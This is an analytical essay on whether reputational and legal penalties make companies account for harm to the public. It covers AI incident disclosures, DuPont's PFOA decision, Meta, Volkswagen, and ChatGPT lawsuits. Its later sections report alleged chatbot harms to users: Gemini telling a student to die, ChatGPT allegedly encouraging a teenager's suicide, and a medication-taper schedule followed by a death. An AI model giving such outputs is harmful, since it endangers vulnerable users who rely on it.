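Event studies also can't cover companies without a share price, such as OpenAI. In a large collection of AI incidents, OpenAI accounted for more than any company registered with the SEC except Alphabet, the parent of Google. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), the source of that collection, examines which harms companies regard as a financial risk, rather than how share prices respond. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings the companies made before and after each one, and checked whether the filings mentioned that type of risk.

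The filings mentioned the type of risk in 67% of incidents involving system failures, such as errors, breakdowns and security holes, but in 2% of those involving "social system harms", such as disinformation, surveillance and damage to the news media. The share of incidents that the filings missed also rose with the breadth of the harm, from 41% when it fell on individuals or organisations to 78% when it fell on society. In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a kind of risk that Alphabet's filings had already covered. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings contained no matching risk before or after the incident.

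Companies might disclose some types of risk more often than others, regardless of what goes wrong. Allmendinger and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. Companies had disclosed 1% of the social system harms in advance, compared with the 29% expected by chance.

Fraud is an exception among the more direct harms. The filings did not cover 42% of incidents in which criminals used companies' systems to defraud people. In many of these, such as deepfake advertisements for scams on Facebook, the people who fell for the scam were harmed but the platform lost little, partly because the law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

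The findings are limited because Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies disclosed, not how much the incidents hurt them. A company may have kept quiet about a harm that did hurt it. They also used AI models to classify the incidents and filings, although a human coder agreed closely with the models on samples. Finally, they counted a disclosure as matching an incident if both involved the same broad type of risk, which if anything makes companies' disclosures look better than they are.

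This gap can shrink. Before 2024, the filings missed 85% of incidents in which AI systems produced discriminatory or toxic content about groups of people, but since then they have missed only 3%. The cause is hard to identify because companies disclosed many kinds of AI risk more often after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the European Union introduced new rules over the same period. But harm to people who have no contract with a company can become a financial risk if enough other people get angry about it or a regulator can fine the company.

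Disclosing a risk may make reputational damage a weaker signal of harm. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and others in which share prices fell less after an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors had presumably allowed for it. The company therefore loses less, even though the disclosure does not leave the victims any better off.

### Large losses after little harm

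Companies can also lose a great deal of value when hardly anybody has suffered. In February 2023, Google advertised its new chatbot, Bard, with an answer that credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken one almost two decades earlier. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% on the day the press reported the mistake, a loss of about $100 billion. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna associate each death or serious injury with a loss of $164m, so a loss of $100 billion would correspond to about 600 deaths or serious injuries.

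A year later, users found that Google's Gemini image generator produced pictures of Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers, and complained that it was reluctant to show white people at all. Google stopped it from making pictures of people. The following Monday, Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4%, reducing its market value by roughly $90 billion. The pictures offended some people, and false images of history may do some damage, but the damage is very unlikely to have come anywhere near that sum.

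The table sets these falls beside the disasters that Capelle-Blancard and Laguna describe. The periods differ, so only the large differences mean much.

| Event | Harm to the public | Fall in the company's value |
|---|---|---|
| Bhopal gas leak, India, 1984 | Thousands dead | 27% in a month |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Alaska, 1989 | A long stretch of polluted coast | 9% in three weeks |
| AZF chemical plant, France, 2001 | 30 dead, 2,500 injured, over 10,000 homes affected | About 3% in the first days |
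| BP refinery, Texas, 2005 | 15 dead, more than 170 injured | About 3% in the first days |
| Bard advertisement, 2023 | None to speak of | Nearly 8% in a day |
| Gemini images, 2024 | Offence, and some false pictures of history | More than 4% in a day |

Bhopal was the worst of these disasters and brought the largest percentage fall in company value, so the falls had some relation to the harm. But for Union Carbide, the American company behind the plant, the 27% fall was only about $1 billion, or less than $1 million for each person killed.

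The figures for Alphabet are raw falls in the share price, not abnormal returns, and the wider American market also fell by about 1% on the day of the Bard mistake. Investors may have had other reasons to sell. Those who reacted to the mistake were probably worried about Google's competitive position rather than about the public being misled on astronomy. Microsoft had just announced a chatbot for its own search engine, and the mistake suggested that Google was falling behind in the business that brought in most of its revenue. Investors who sold for that reason may have judged Google's prospects sensibly. A risk manager who responds by putting embarrassing demonstrations at the top of the register has correctly identified a risk to Alphabet, but the episode offers no evidence about what can harm the public.

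The same unpredictability troubled the American bank regulators who dropped reputational risk from their supervision. Their complaint does not contradict the large penalties in the British study, because those are averages across companies whose misconduct was already public, while an examiner has to judge a single bank before anyone knows what it has done.

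## Harm that surfaces decades later

The share-price studies all start from the day the public learned about the misconduct. For some harms, that day comes decades after the decision that caused them. The best-documented example is DuPont's use of PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. Lawsuits forced the company to hand over thousands of internal documents, which Shapira and Zingales used to work out what its executives knew in 1984, when they decided to keep releasing PFOA, and whether the decision made money.

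### What DuPont knew in 1984

DuPont started using PFOA at its West Virginia plant in 1951. By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that the chemical enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits, and in 1979 the company's laboratory reported that PFOA killed dogs. By then DuPont also knew that the chemical does not break down in the environment and builds up in the body, so the damage from even a brief exposure might not show for decades.

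In 1981, 3M, which supplied DuPont with PFOA, told the company about a study in which the fetuses of exposed rats developed eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven workers who had handled PFOA while pregnant, and two were born with eye and nostril defects. Seven babies are too few to establish a cause, but under DuPont's guidelines a rate of one in five was alarming. The company moved women out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the plant's neighbours.

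In 1984, employees quietly collected tap water near the plant, and tests found PFOA in it. That May, the heads of DuPont's nine business units met some of its scientists and lawyers to consider three options:

1. Stop using PFOA.
2. Keep using it, but pay for abatement, meaning equipment such as an incinerator to cut the emissions.
3. Keep using it without abatement.

The executives understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they estimated that replacing PFOA would put profits of $100m to $200m a year at risk. They chose the third option, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

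The second option would have protected those profits too. According to the memo of the meeting, an incinerator would have cost $1m to build and $1m a year to run. Shapira and Zingales compare that cost, $19m in present value, with at least $369m of damage to health. The damage figure covers extra cases of six diseases that an independent panel later linked to PFOA, among the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts. For kidney cancer, they assumed 21 extra cases a year. They counted the cost of treatment and $3.6m for each life lost, but left out the suffering of survivors, damage to the environment and harm to anyone living further away.

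Parts of this estimate may be too high, although Shapira and Zingales call it "ultraconservative". They assume 140 extra cases of thyroid disease a year, or about 4,000 between 1984 and 2013, but they report that doctors had diagnosed only 3,500 residents with any of the six diseases by 2012. Some people may have died, moved away or never seen a doctor, but the gap is large. The incinerator would still have been worth building if the true health cost had been a tenth of their estimate, so the gap doesn't change the conclusion.

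DuPont disputes this account of its motives. In a statement to Chicago Booth's *When It Makes Sense to Pollute*, the company said it had acted in the good-faith belief that low levels of exposure were harmless. It added that the juries in later trials never heard the scientific evidence on whether PFOA caused the plaintiffs' illnesses. Zingales called the statement "highly misleading" and pointed out that both sides had agreed to accept the independent panel's conclusions.

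The documents partly support DuPont. The memo of the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that low exposure was not a health hazard, although it left out key findings. Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence that senior managers consciously decided to harm anyone. But DuPont was much more careful with its workers than with its neighbours. The executives heard that workers' exposure was below the company's limits, while the memo contains no limit for the neighbours and no assurance that their water was safe. Workers probably faced higher exposure, which would justify some of the difference. DuPont also already monitored its workers, so an illness among them was easier to connect with the plant.

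### How delay shrinks the penalty

DuPont paid about $470m in settlements, fines and related costs in 2005 and another $670m in 2017. Shapira and Zingales also give a simpler version of the sum, in which the company pays $1bn in 2017, 33 years after the decision, and this is worth $100m in 1984. The implied discount rate r solves

$1bn / (1 + r)^33 = $100m,

so (1 + r)^33 = 10 and r is about 7.2% a year. In other words, if DuPont had invested $100m at 7.2% in 1984, it would have had the whole $1bn by 2017.

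Their full calculation uses a 9.8% rate, roughly what the American government paid on short-term debt in 1984. That rate discounts each payment more than 7.2% would, but about 40% of the money fell due in 2005, so the two versions give the same total.

The table applies the 7.2% rate to a $1bn penalty paid after different delays. The last column shows how likely the penalty must be for the $19m incinerator to pay for itself.

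| Delay before the company pays | Value of $1bn when it decides | Break-even chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000m | 2% |
| 10 years | $500m | 4% |
| 20 years | $250m | 8% |
| 33 years | $100m | 19% |

Shapira and Zingales find that if DuPont had made the same payments ten years earlier, the break-even chance would have fallen from 19% to 7.4%. The 19% is approximate. Their $19m estimate of the incinerator's cost appears to include running costs that continue forever, but DuPont stopped using PFOA in 2013. Counting running costs only up to then reduces the estimate to about $15m and the break-even chance to about 15%.

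Even an executive certain of getting caught would have faced a legal bill of only 27% of the estimated health costs. With a 19% chance of getting caught, the expected bill was about 5% of those costs.

These figures leave out lost reputation, which could in principle have changed the decision. Suppose an executive thought there was a 5% chance of getting caught. For the incinerator to pay, the total loss from being caught would have to be worth about $376m in 1984. Fines and damages accounted for $100m of that, so customers, investors and staff would have had to inflict the other $276m. Compounded at 7.2% a year, that $276m comes to almost $2.8bn by 2017, far more than the legal penalties. But studies of polluters have found an average reputational penalty too small to distinguish from zero.

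The arithmetic shows that a manager who cared only about shareholder value could have made this choice, but not that anyone at DuPont did this calculation. According to Shapira and Zingales, though, the managers explicitly considered the risk of bad publicity and went ahead anyway.

### Managers who left before the scandal

Economists often assume that managers stay honest because a scandal could damage their careers. Most of DuPont's 1984 board had stopped working before the press began covering PFOA in 2003. Shapira and Zingales also checked what happened to the reputations of the executives who sent or received the internal documents. They searched two newspaper databases for articles from 1984 to 2015 that mentioned these people together with terms such as "PFOA", "Teflon" and "carcinogenic".

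Of the people involved in DuPont's decision to keep using PFOA, the only one found in the critical coverage was the chief medical officer, who later had to testify. His department had wanted to stop using the chemical, but the business executives who overruled it did not appear. Journalists who wanted a comment contacted the people then running DuPont, not those who had run it 20 years earlier. Directors from the time of the decision who were still working in 2003 also escaped damage to their reputations, because the coverage did not connect them with PFOA.

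Some leaders' reputations even improved. The *Wall Street Journal* obituary of Richard Heckert, a director in 1984 and chief executive from 1986 to 1989, described him as an environmental visionary. Chad Holliday, who ran DuPont for most of the 2000s, wrote a book on sustainable business and later chaired the boards of Bank of America and Shell. Both companies cited his commitment to sustainability when they chose him.

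The search ended in 2015, before a long *New York Times* article and a Hollywood film brought the case to a much larger audience. It could also have missed managers who lost job offers without any newspaper reporting it. The documents don't show that the 1984 board took part in the decision, so the directors' clean records are weak evidence of whether the press would have blamed them if it had known more.

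Still, a manager in 1984 had little personal reason to build the incinerator. Board members' bonuses depended partly on the company's earnings, so spending on abatement could only reduce those bonuses. The benefit to DuPont's reputation would mainly have helped whoever was in charge when the story broke.

### The advantage of not finding out

PFOA's harm to people was delayed, dispersed and probabilistic, the kind of harm that Shapira and Zingales expect reputation not to deter. It came to light because the Tennants, a farming family, lost their cattle in the mid-1990s after the herd drank from a creek near a DuPont landfill. The deaths were hard to miss because they happened quickly and on a single farm. Shapira and Zingales suggest that if DuPont had dumped less or lined the landfill, the public might still not know about PFOA.

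A long delay also gives a company time to influence what other people learn. In 1994, DuPont executives received numbered copies of a memo on PFOA's effects and had to return them for shredding. A company lawyer ran workshops on what employees should avoid writing down. After the Tennants complained, DuPont and the regulator jointly appointed a team to investigate, and the team replaced the company's limit of 1 part per billion with a limit of 150.

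In 1991, DuPont scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure further. Executives refused and decided to "do the study after we are sued".

Once facts about PFOA began to emerge, DuPont stood to benefit from doubt about them. In 2003, a consultancy called the Weinberg Group offered to help DuPont publish articles disputing that PFOA caused birth defects, and to hire leading scientists to keep them from advising the plaintiffs. The offer does not prove that DuPont carried out the plan. A year later, a journal accepted a paper on PFOA's effects on the plant's neighbours, then withdrew its acceptance. Shapira and Zingales could not confirm that DuPont was involved, and the journal's new editor denied it. But DuPont repeatedly argued that the paper's findings were doubtful because it had not been published.

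A company that manages backlash can gain from not knowing whether it is doing harm. Suppose the dust from the cart maker's tyres has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and would then do $100m of harm. A study costing $0.5m would settle the question, and a $10m filter would prevent the harm. (All these figures are invented.)

Without the study, the company does not install a filter. If the dust is dangerous, there is a 5% chance that outsiders trace the illness to the company, costing it $40m. The expected loss is therefore $2m if the dust is dangerous and $1m overall.

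The study could make the company's position worse. If the result is bad, an employee could leak it or a court could demand it. Suppose this raises the chance of exposure to 15%, and the loss to $80m because outsiders can prove that the company knew. The expected loss is then $12m, so the company buys the $10m filter. Doing the study therefore costs the company $5.5m on average ($0.5m for the study plus a 50% chance of buying the filter), compared with $1m for staying ignorant. For the public, the study would reduce the expected harm from $50m to nothing.

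The incentive reverses if exposure is quick and certain. A company that knew it would lose $40m soon after hurting anyone would fit the $10m filter even without a study. It would then want the study, because there is a 50% chance of learning that the filter is unnecessary and saving the $10m. A study of harm that may take 30 years to surface is less attractive because it mostly creates evidence against the company.

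DuPont's experience suggests that knowing about a danger can increase a company's penalty. Plaintiffs obtained emails in which the company's lawyer discussed what managers knew about PFOA. Courts award punitive damages only if a company consciously disregarded a danger, and the emails helped show that DuPont had.

The law gave companies another reason not to investigate a chemical's risks. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not order tests of a chemical already on the market, such as PFOA, unless it had evidence of a substantial risk. In practice, that evidence had to come from the company, which had to report it only if it believed such a risk existed. Shapira and Zingales therefore propose remedies aimed mainly at bringing information out sooner.

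### Meta's research on its users

Recent allegations against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, raise the same question about harm that surfaces within years instead of decades. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) reports on a court filing by American school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms. According to the filing, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on Project Mercury, a study of the effects of deactivating Facebook.

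Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025), a longer version of the report, gives the alleged finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filing, Meta then called off further work and blamed the findings on the "existing media narrative" about the company. An employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes. The filing also says that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

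Meta denies that it buried the research. IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* quotes Meta spokesman Andy Stone accusing the plaintiffs of using "cherry-picked quotes". He said the study was only a pilot within a larger project, and that Meta stopped it because the method was flawed. In his view, it showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it.

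This is a reasonable criticism of the study. Participants knew they had given up Facebook for a week, so their expectations could have produced some or all of the improvement. But a flawed pilot with a worrying result is normally a reason to design a better study, so the most important open question is what Meta did next. The filing alleges that Meta stopped investigating, while Stone says it has spent more than a decade researching the issues that matter most.

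Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports on testimony from later litigation, in which a senior data analyst at Meta told a Tennessee jury that the company should not publish its research on users. He said he had seen after a famous leak how outsiders could misinterpret and misrepresent it. He may well be right about the leak. But if publishing research brings a company backlash whether or not the criticism is fair, the company has a reason to keep even honest research secret.

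The documents in Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* are closer to the Weinberg Group's proposal. They record an internal goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who has linked social media to worsening mental health. They also indicate that Meta turned down employees who wanted to study its effects on teenagers. The second point is more serious, because companies are entitled to argue with their critics.

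No verdict has settled whether Meta suppressed Project Mercury. In August 2026, lawyers for 29 states told a court in California that Meta had covered up its research on teenagers (Kerr, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*, 2026). About a week later, Meta agreed to pay $17bn and strengthen its protections for children (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The deal covered 47 states. It ended the trial before Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could testify as expected (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

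In a separate case in March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6m. Meta has appealed, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). At the end of October, The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reported that Meta had also settled with two teenagers as their trial was starting. Thousands of cases were still pending, and the companies continued to deny that they had designed their platforms to addict young people.

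If the allegations are true, delay protected Meta much less than it protected DuPont. Only six years passed between Project Mercury and the settlement with the states. At a discount rate of 9.8%, a six-year delay cuts a penalty's value by about 43%, and a 33-year delay cuts it by about 95%. The $17bn was more than a quarter of Meta's profit for 2025, which the Los Angeles Times article *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026) puts at about $60bn.

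But Meta's loss came through the courts. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $64bn, above Wall Street's forecasts, so advertisers had not left in large numbers. Managers at other companies could learn from the case to look for harm earlier and fix it, or to never commission a study that a court might read.

### How much one case can show

Shapira and Zingales studied only DuPont and do not claim to show how common such decisions are. They chose it because under standard theory it was an unlikely offender. It was rich enough to pay for abatement, employed leading toxicologists and had a long record of caring about its reputation. Zingales told Chicago Booth that if such decisions can happen in the "best possible company", they can happen anywhere. If reputation couldn't stop DuPont, it can't be relied on to stop companies with less to lose.

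One case shows only that this can happen. Researchers know about DuPont because its secret came out. Companies that quietly built the incinerator left no scandal to study, and companies whose secrets never came out are missing too, so it is hard to say whether the known cases make the problem look more or less common than it is.

DuPont was also more likely to offend, in some respects, than its reputation suggests. It had an unusually profitable chemical to protect, and it was the largest employer in the area, which discouraged workers and neighbours from speaking out. Its good name may even have made it less afraid of scandal because, as Shapira and Zingales point out, people tend to excuse bad news about an admired company as a one-off mistake.

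An EPA amnesty in 1991 provides better evidence that companies other than DuPont often withheld information from the regulator. It let chemical companies report risks late for reduced penalties, and they sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years. Many of these probably concerned minor risks, and none shows that a company knowingly chose to harm people.

### Companies that outlive their managers

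DuPont was founded in 1802. A company that expects to last for centuries should worry about a scandal 30 years from now, and so should its shareholders, because the value of their shares depends on profits earned long after today's managers retire.

This objection is partly right, because a valuable brand usually grows. Suppose a scandal will destroy a fixed percentage of a brand's value in 33 years. If the brand grows at 4.2% a year, the inflation rate Americans expected in 1984, and the discount rate is 9.8%, the loss counts about 18% as much in today's decision as it would if the scandal happened now. The loss of a fixed sum would count only about 5% as much. If the brand grows as fast as the discount rate, delay does not reduce the loss's weight.

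A company can also distance itself from past harm by moving the business responsible into a new company. DuPont did this with Chemours shortly before it lost the first of a series of test cases over PFOA. Shapira and Zingales do not claim that the lawsuits were the main reason for the move, and the judge warned that it would not necessarily protect DuPont from liability. But DuPont could then refer journalists to Chemours.

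Long-term owners can protect a brand only from dangers they know about. At least five of DuPont's directors in 1984 belonged to the founding family, the kind of owners most likely to think generations ahead, but the internal documents contain no sign that the board took part in the PFOA decision. The lawyer who spent almost 20 years fighting the company later questioned its chief executive under oath and came away believing that the executive had not known the damaging details.

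## Harm spread thin or impossible to trace

The dust from the cart maker's tyres could make people ill within days and still cost the firm nothing. Each pedestrian might get only a sore throat, which is hardly worth a complaint. Or a few might get severe asthma on a street full of buses and lorries, where no doctor can tell whose dust caused it.

The sore throats are a diffuse harm: the harm is small for each victim or shows up only as a higher rate of illness across many people. The asthma is an unattributable harm. It may ruin the victim's life, but nobody can trace it to one company, because many sources contribute, many people get asthma anyway, or the records are missing. In the formula for the company's expected loss, diffuse harm lowers detection and leverage, while unattributable harm lowers attribution. Air pollution usually involves both problems, which makes them easy to confuse,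 but each can occur alone.

| | People can trace it to one company | People cannot trace it to one company |
|---|---|---|
| **Large for each victim** | A cart with failed brakes hits a pedestrian | Cancer caused by the drug DES |
| **Small for each victim, or only a raised rate** | Volkswagen's excess diesel fumes | Fine particles from all road traffic |

DES was a synthetic hormone that American doctors gave to pregnant women until 1971 to prevent miscarriage. Some of the daughters later developed a cancer so rare in other young women that its cause was seldom in doubt. But about 200 companies had made the drug, and decades later few families knew whose pills the mother had taken. A company with 5% of the market could truthfully have told each victim that it had probably not made the pills her mother took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let victims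 claim damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share.

### One case in six

For many diseases, even the cause is uncertain. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 people get a disease each year, and one company's emissions raise that by 20%, to 120. The emissions then cause 20 of the 120 cases, or one in six. In general, if exposure multiplies the rate of a disease by R (the relative risk), the fraction of exposed cases that it causes is

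(R – 1) / R.

For R = 1.2, this is 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%. All 120 patients have the same disease, and often no test can separate the 20 from the 100.

Civil courts generally ask whether the company more likely than not caused the claimant's illness. If the claimant has only statistical evidence, R must be above 2. The table shows what happens if a court applies that rule strictly.

| Relative risk | Cases per 100,000 | Cases the company caused | Chance that it caused any one case | Cases it pays for |
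|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 120 | 20 | 17% | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| 2.5 | 250 | 150 | 60% | 250 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 1,000 |

A company that causes 100 cases pays for none of them, while one that causes 150 pays for 250. If the court instead made the company pay each of the 120 patients a sixth of their loss, its total payment would match the harm it caused, but most of the money would go to people it had not hurt.

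Real cases are less mechanical, because claimants can add evidence about themselves, such as unusually heavy exposure. The one-in-six figure may also be too low. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) pointed out that an exposure can cause people to develop a disease earlier than they otherwise would have. The calculation does not count all of these people as victims.

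A raised rate is also hard to notice. In a town of 10,000 people, the 20% increase means 12 cases a year instead of 10, and chance alone commonly changes the count by about three from year to year. Even a researcher who knew the normal rate exactly would need about 200,000 exposed people to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase within a year.

### Who Volkswagen paid

Volkswagen's emissions fraud is an example of a diffuse harm that people traced to one company. In September 2015, the carmaker admitted fitting "defeat devices" to 11 million diesel cars. This software recognised a laboratory test and made the car appear to meet the standard (Chu, 2017, *Volkswagen's excess emissions will lead to 1,200 premature deaths in Europe*). On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which help to form fine particles and ozone.

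No doctor could identify anyone killed by the excess emissions from Volkswagen's cars, so researchers had to model the deaths. In *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health*, Barrett, Speth and colleagues (2015) used road tests of two cars to estimate the excess emissions of all 482,000 affected cars in the United States. They mapped the emissions, used an atmospheric model to estimate how much more pollution people breathed, and applied death rates from earlier studies of air pollution. They estimated that excess emissions between 2008 and 2015 caused 59 early deaths, at a social cost of about $450m. Every step adds uncertainty, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 10 to 150 deaths.

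By comparison, Barrett and colleagues cite an official estimate that fine particles caused about 160,000 early deaths in the country in 2010. Nobody looking at death statistics would have noticed another 59. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring exhaust fumes rather than by finding sick people.

The harm in Europe was larger. Chossière, Malina and colleagues (2017), in *Public health impacts of excess NOx emissions from Volkswagen diesel passenger vehicles*, studied the roughly 2.6 million affected cars in Germany, which on average emitted over four times the European limit. They estimated 1,200 early deaths across Europe. According to Corporations and Health Watch's *Public health impact of excess nitrous oxides emissions*, they also calculated that fixing the cars by the end of 2017 would prevent another 2,600 early deaths.

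Volkswagen's German cars caused the most deaths, but the company paid far more in the United States than in Germany. In 2016 it agreed to spend up to $14.7bn in the United States, including about $10bn to buy back cars and compensate owners. Most of the rest was for reducing pollution and promoting electric cars. In January 2017 it agreed to another $4.3bn in criminal and civil penalties. German prosecutors fined the company €1bn in 2018, and in 2020 it offered German owners up to €830m in a collective settlement.

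| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Affected cars | 482,000 | About 2.6 million |
| Estimated early deaths | 59 | 1,200 across Europe |
| Main fines and settlements | About $19bn | About €1.8bn |
| Paid per car | About $39,000 | About €700 |
| Paid per estimated death | About $320m | About €1.5m |

These totals are rough, because the American one includes some larger cars that Barrett and colleagues left out, and many Germans won compensation in separate lawsuits. But no plausible correction would close the gap.

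In the United States, most of the money went to deceived buyers, whom Volkswagen could find in its sales records. Germany had five times as many deceived buyers, but American law gave buyers and regulators far more leverage, which helps explain the difference between the countries. Barrett and colleagues note that American law allowed penalties of up to $37,500 for each car that broke the rules, and they put the possible total at about $20bn. That maximum depended on how many cars Volkswagen had sold, so deaths from the fumes didn't affect it.

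The reactions of customers and investors did not track the deaths either. Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two days in September 2015, more than a month before Barrett and colleagues published their estimate of the deaths. Its American sales fell, partly because it stopped selling diesels there, but in 2016 the group sold a record 10.3 million vehicles worldwide.

The American payments were about 40 times the estimated social cost, so Volkswagen did not escape punishment. Even if it had put its chance of getting caught at only 3%, its expected loss would have been more than $450m. But the size of the penalty depended on the fraud. *Impacts and mitigation of excess diesel-related NOx emissions in 11 major vehicle markets* (Anenberg et al., 2017) estimated that diesel vehicles of all makes that exceeded their certified emission limits on the road caused about 38,000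 early deaths in 2015. Most of those vehicles had no proven defeat device, and their makers faced no penalty close to Volkswagen's.

### Named victims and large numbers

Psychologists also explain why modelled deaths cause so little outrage by the identified-victim effect, in which people respond more strongly to one identified person than to statistics about many. *Sympathy and Callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) describes an experiment in which people who had just earned $5 could donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43.

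The identifiable victim effect is well known but weak. Lee and Feeley's *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (2016) combined the available experiments and found a correlation of about 0.05 between identifying a victim and giving more help. Maier, Wong and Feldman's *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023) repeated part of the 2007 study with about 1,000 people and found no effect.

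People can also be insensitive to the number of victims. In one survey, Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. But Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, reviewed many such surveys and found that people usually offered more for a larger benefit, even if not in proportion. Share prices also fell further after chemical plant explosions with more casualties, so investors do not ignore the number of victims when somebody can count them.

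None of these experiments measured anger at a company, and giving to a hungry child may be a poor guide to it. The practical advantages of a named victim are more certain. The victim's family can hire a lawyer, show a reporter the evidence and demand documents from the company. Families can't do this when the harm shows up only in statistics, however much sympathy the public feels.

### Distress among ChatGPT's users

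Chatbots produce both kinds of evidence, named victims and large numbers. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over its chatbot, ChatGPT. He had started using it for schoolwork and later told it about suicidal thoughts. His parents accuse the company of designing a defective product that encouraged him and gave him instructions. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI made several changes because of the lawsuit, such as stopping ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, although it relaxed some other mental-health restrictions a month later.

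Two months after the lawsuit, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, this is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

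These figures measure distress among users, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Some of these people would have been just as distressed without it, some may have felt better after using it, and some may have felt worse. The attribution problem is that we can't tell from the figures how many people fall into each group.

A rough calculation shows how much harm or benefit could stay hidden. The World Health Organization estimates that over 720,000 people die by suicide each year. ChatGPT's weekly users were about a tenth of the world's population, so about 70,000 suicides a year would be expected among them even if the chatbot had no effect. (Users differ from the world average in age and nationality, so the true figure could be quite different.) If ChatGPT raised the number by 1%, it would cause about 700 deaths a year, but these would be only about one in 100 suicides among its users. A 1% reduction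 would save about 700 people a year, who would not know that the chatbot had made the difference.

Even the measure of distress is uncertain. OpenAI warns that a system for detecting rare conversations must allow some false alarms to catch enough of the real ones. If the system wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 users who were not suicidal, that error alone would add almost 800,000 people a week to the count, unless OpenAI corrected for it.

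Better research could separate cause from coincidence, but it is difficult to do. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The study was also too small to detect a change in anything as rare as suicide.

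The evidence doesn't show that companies respond to one named boy, as in the Raine case, and ignore a million anonymous users. Besides naming him, the lawsuit accused OpenAI of wrongdoing and quoted conversations, while the October estimates contained no accusation. OpenAI also published the estimates alongside improvements meant for all such users, which it had developed with more than 170 clinicians. It reported that responses falling short of its standards had become 65–80% less common in these kinds of conversation.

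A case with an identified victim can therefore help people who are never identified. The Raine case worked as a warning for managers who want to notice harms, but it is a poor guide to how much harm there is, because the cases that reach court are those with a dramatic outcome and a clear record. OpenAI's improvement figures also measure what the chatbot writes, not how many users came to less harm.

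### What chat records can prove

Chat records make individual cases of harm easier to trace than those caused by pollution. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* describes the case of Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old with severe epilepsy. Her parents allege that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for coming off her medication in about 25 days. She died about two days after her last dose, and a test found that the level of the drug in her body was far below the normal treatment level. People with severe epilepsy sometimes die suddenly even while taking their medication, but the schedule, the timing and the test together are much stronger evidence than a raised rate of illness or death in a population. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older model that the company no longer offers.

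Records are less decisive when a person's state of mind is at issue. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death and says he told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11. Its court filing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, begins, "To the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event". By contrast, LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the boy's parents say that he had no mental health problems or family conflict, and that the police identified long philosophical conversations with AI as a contributing factor. Ruling out other explanations strengthens the family's case, but suicides also occur without obvious earlier signs.

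Records can also show what the company knew. OpenAI flagged the account of the alleged attacker in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada eight months before the shooting, and closed the account without telling the police. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that public relations staff overruled a recommendation to alert the police. OpenAI calls the claims about its decision-making false and denies that public relations played any part. If the allegation is true, concern for reputation kept the company from reporting a danger that its own investigators had already noticed.

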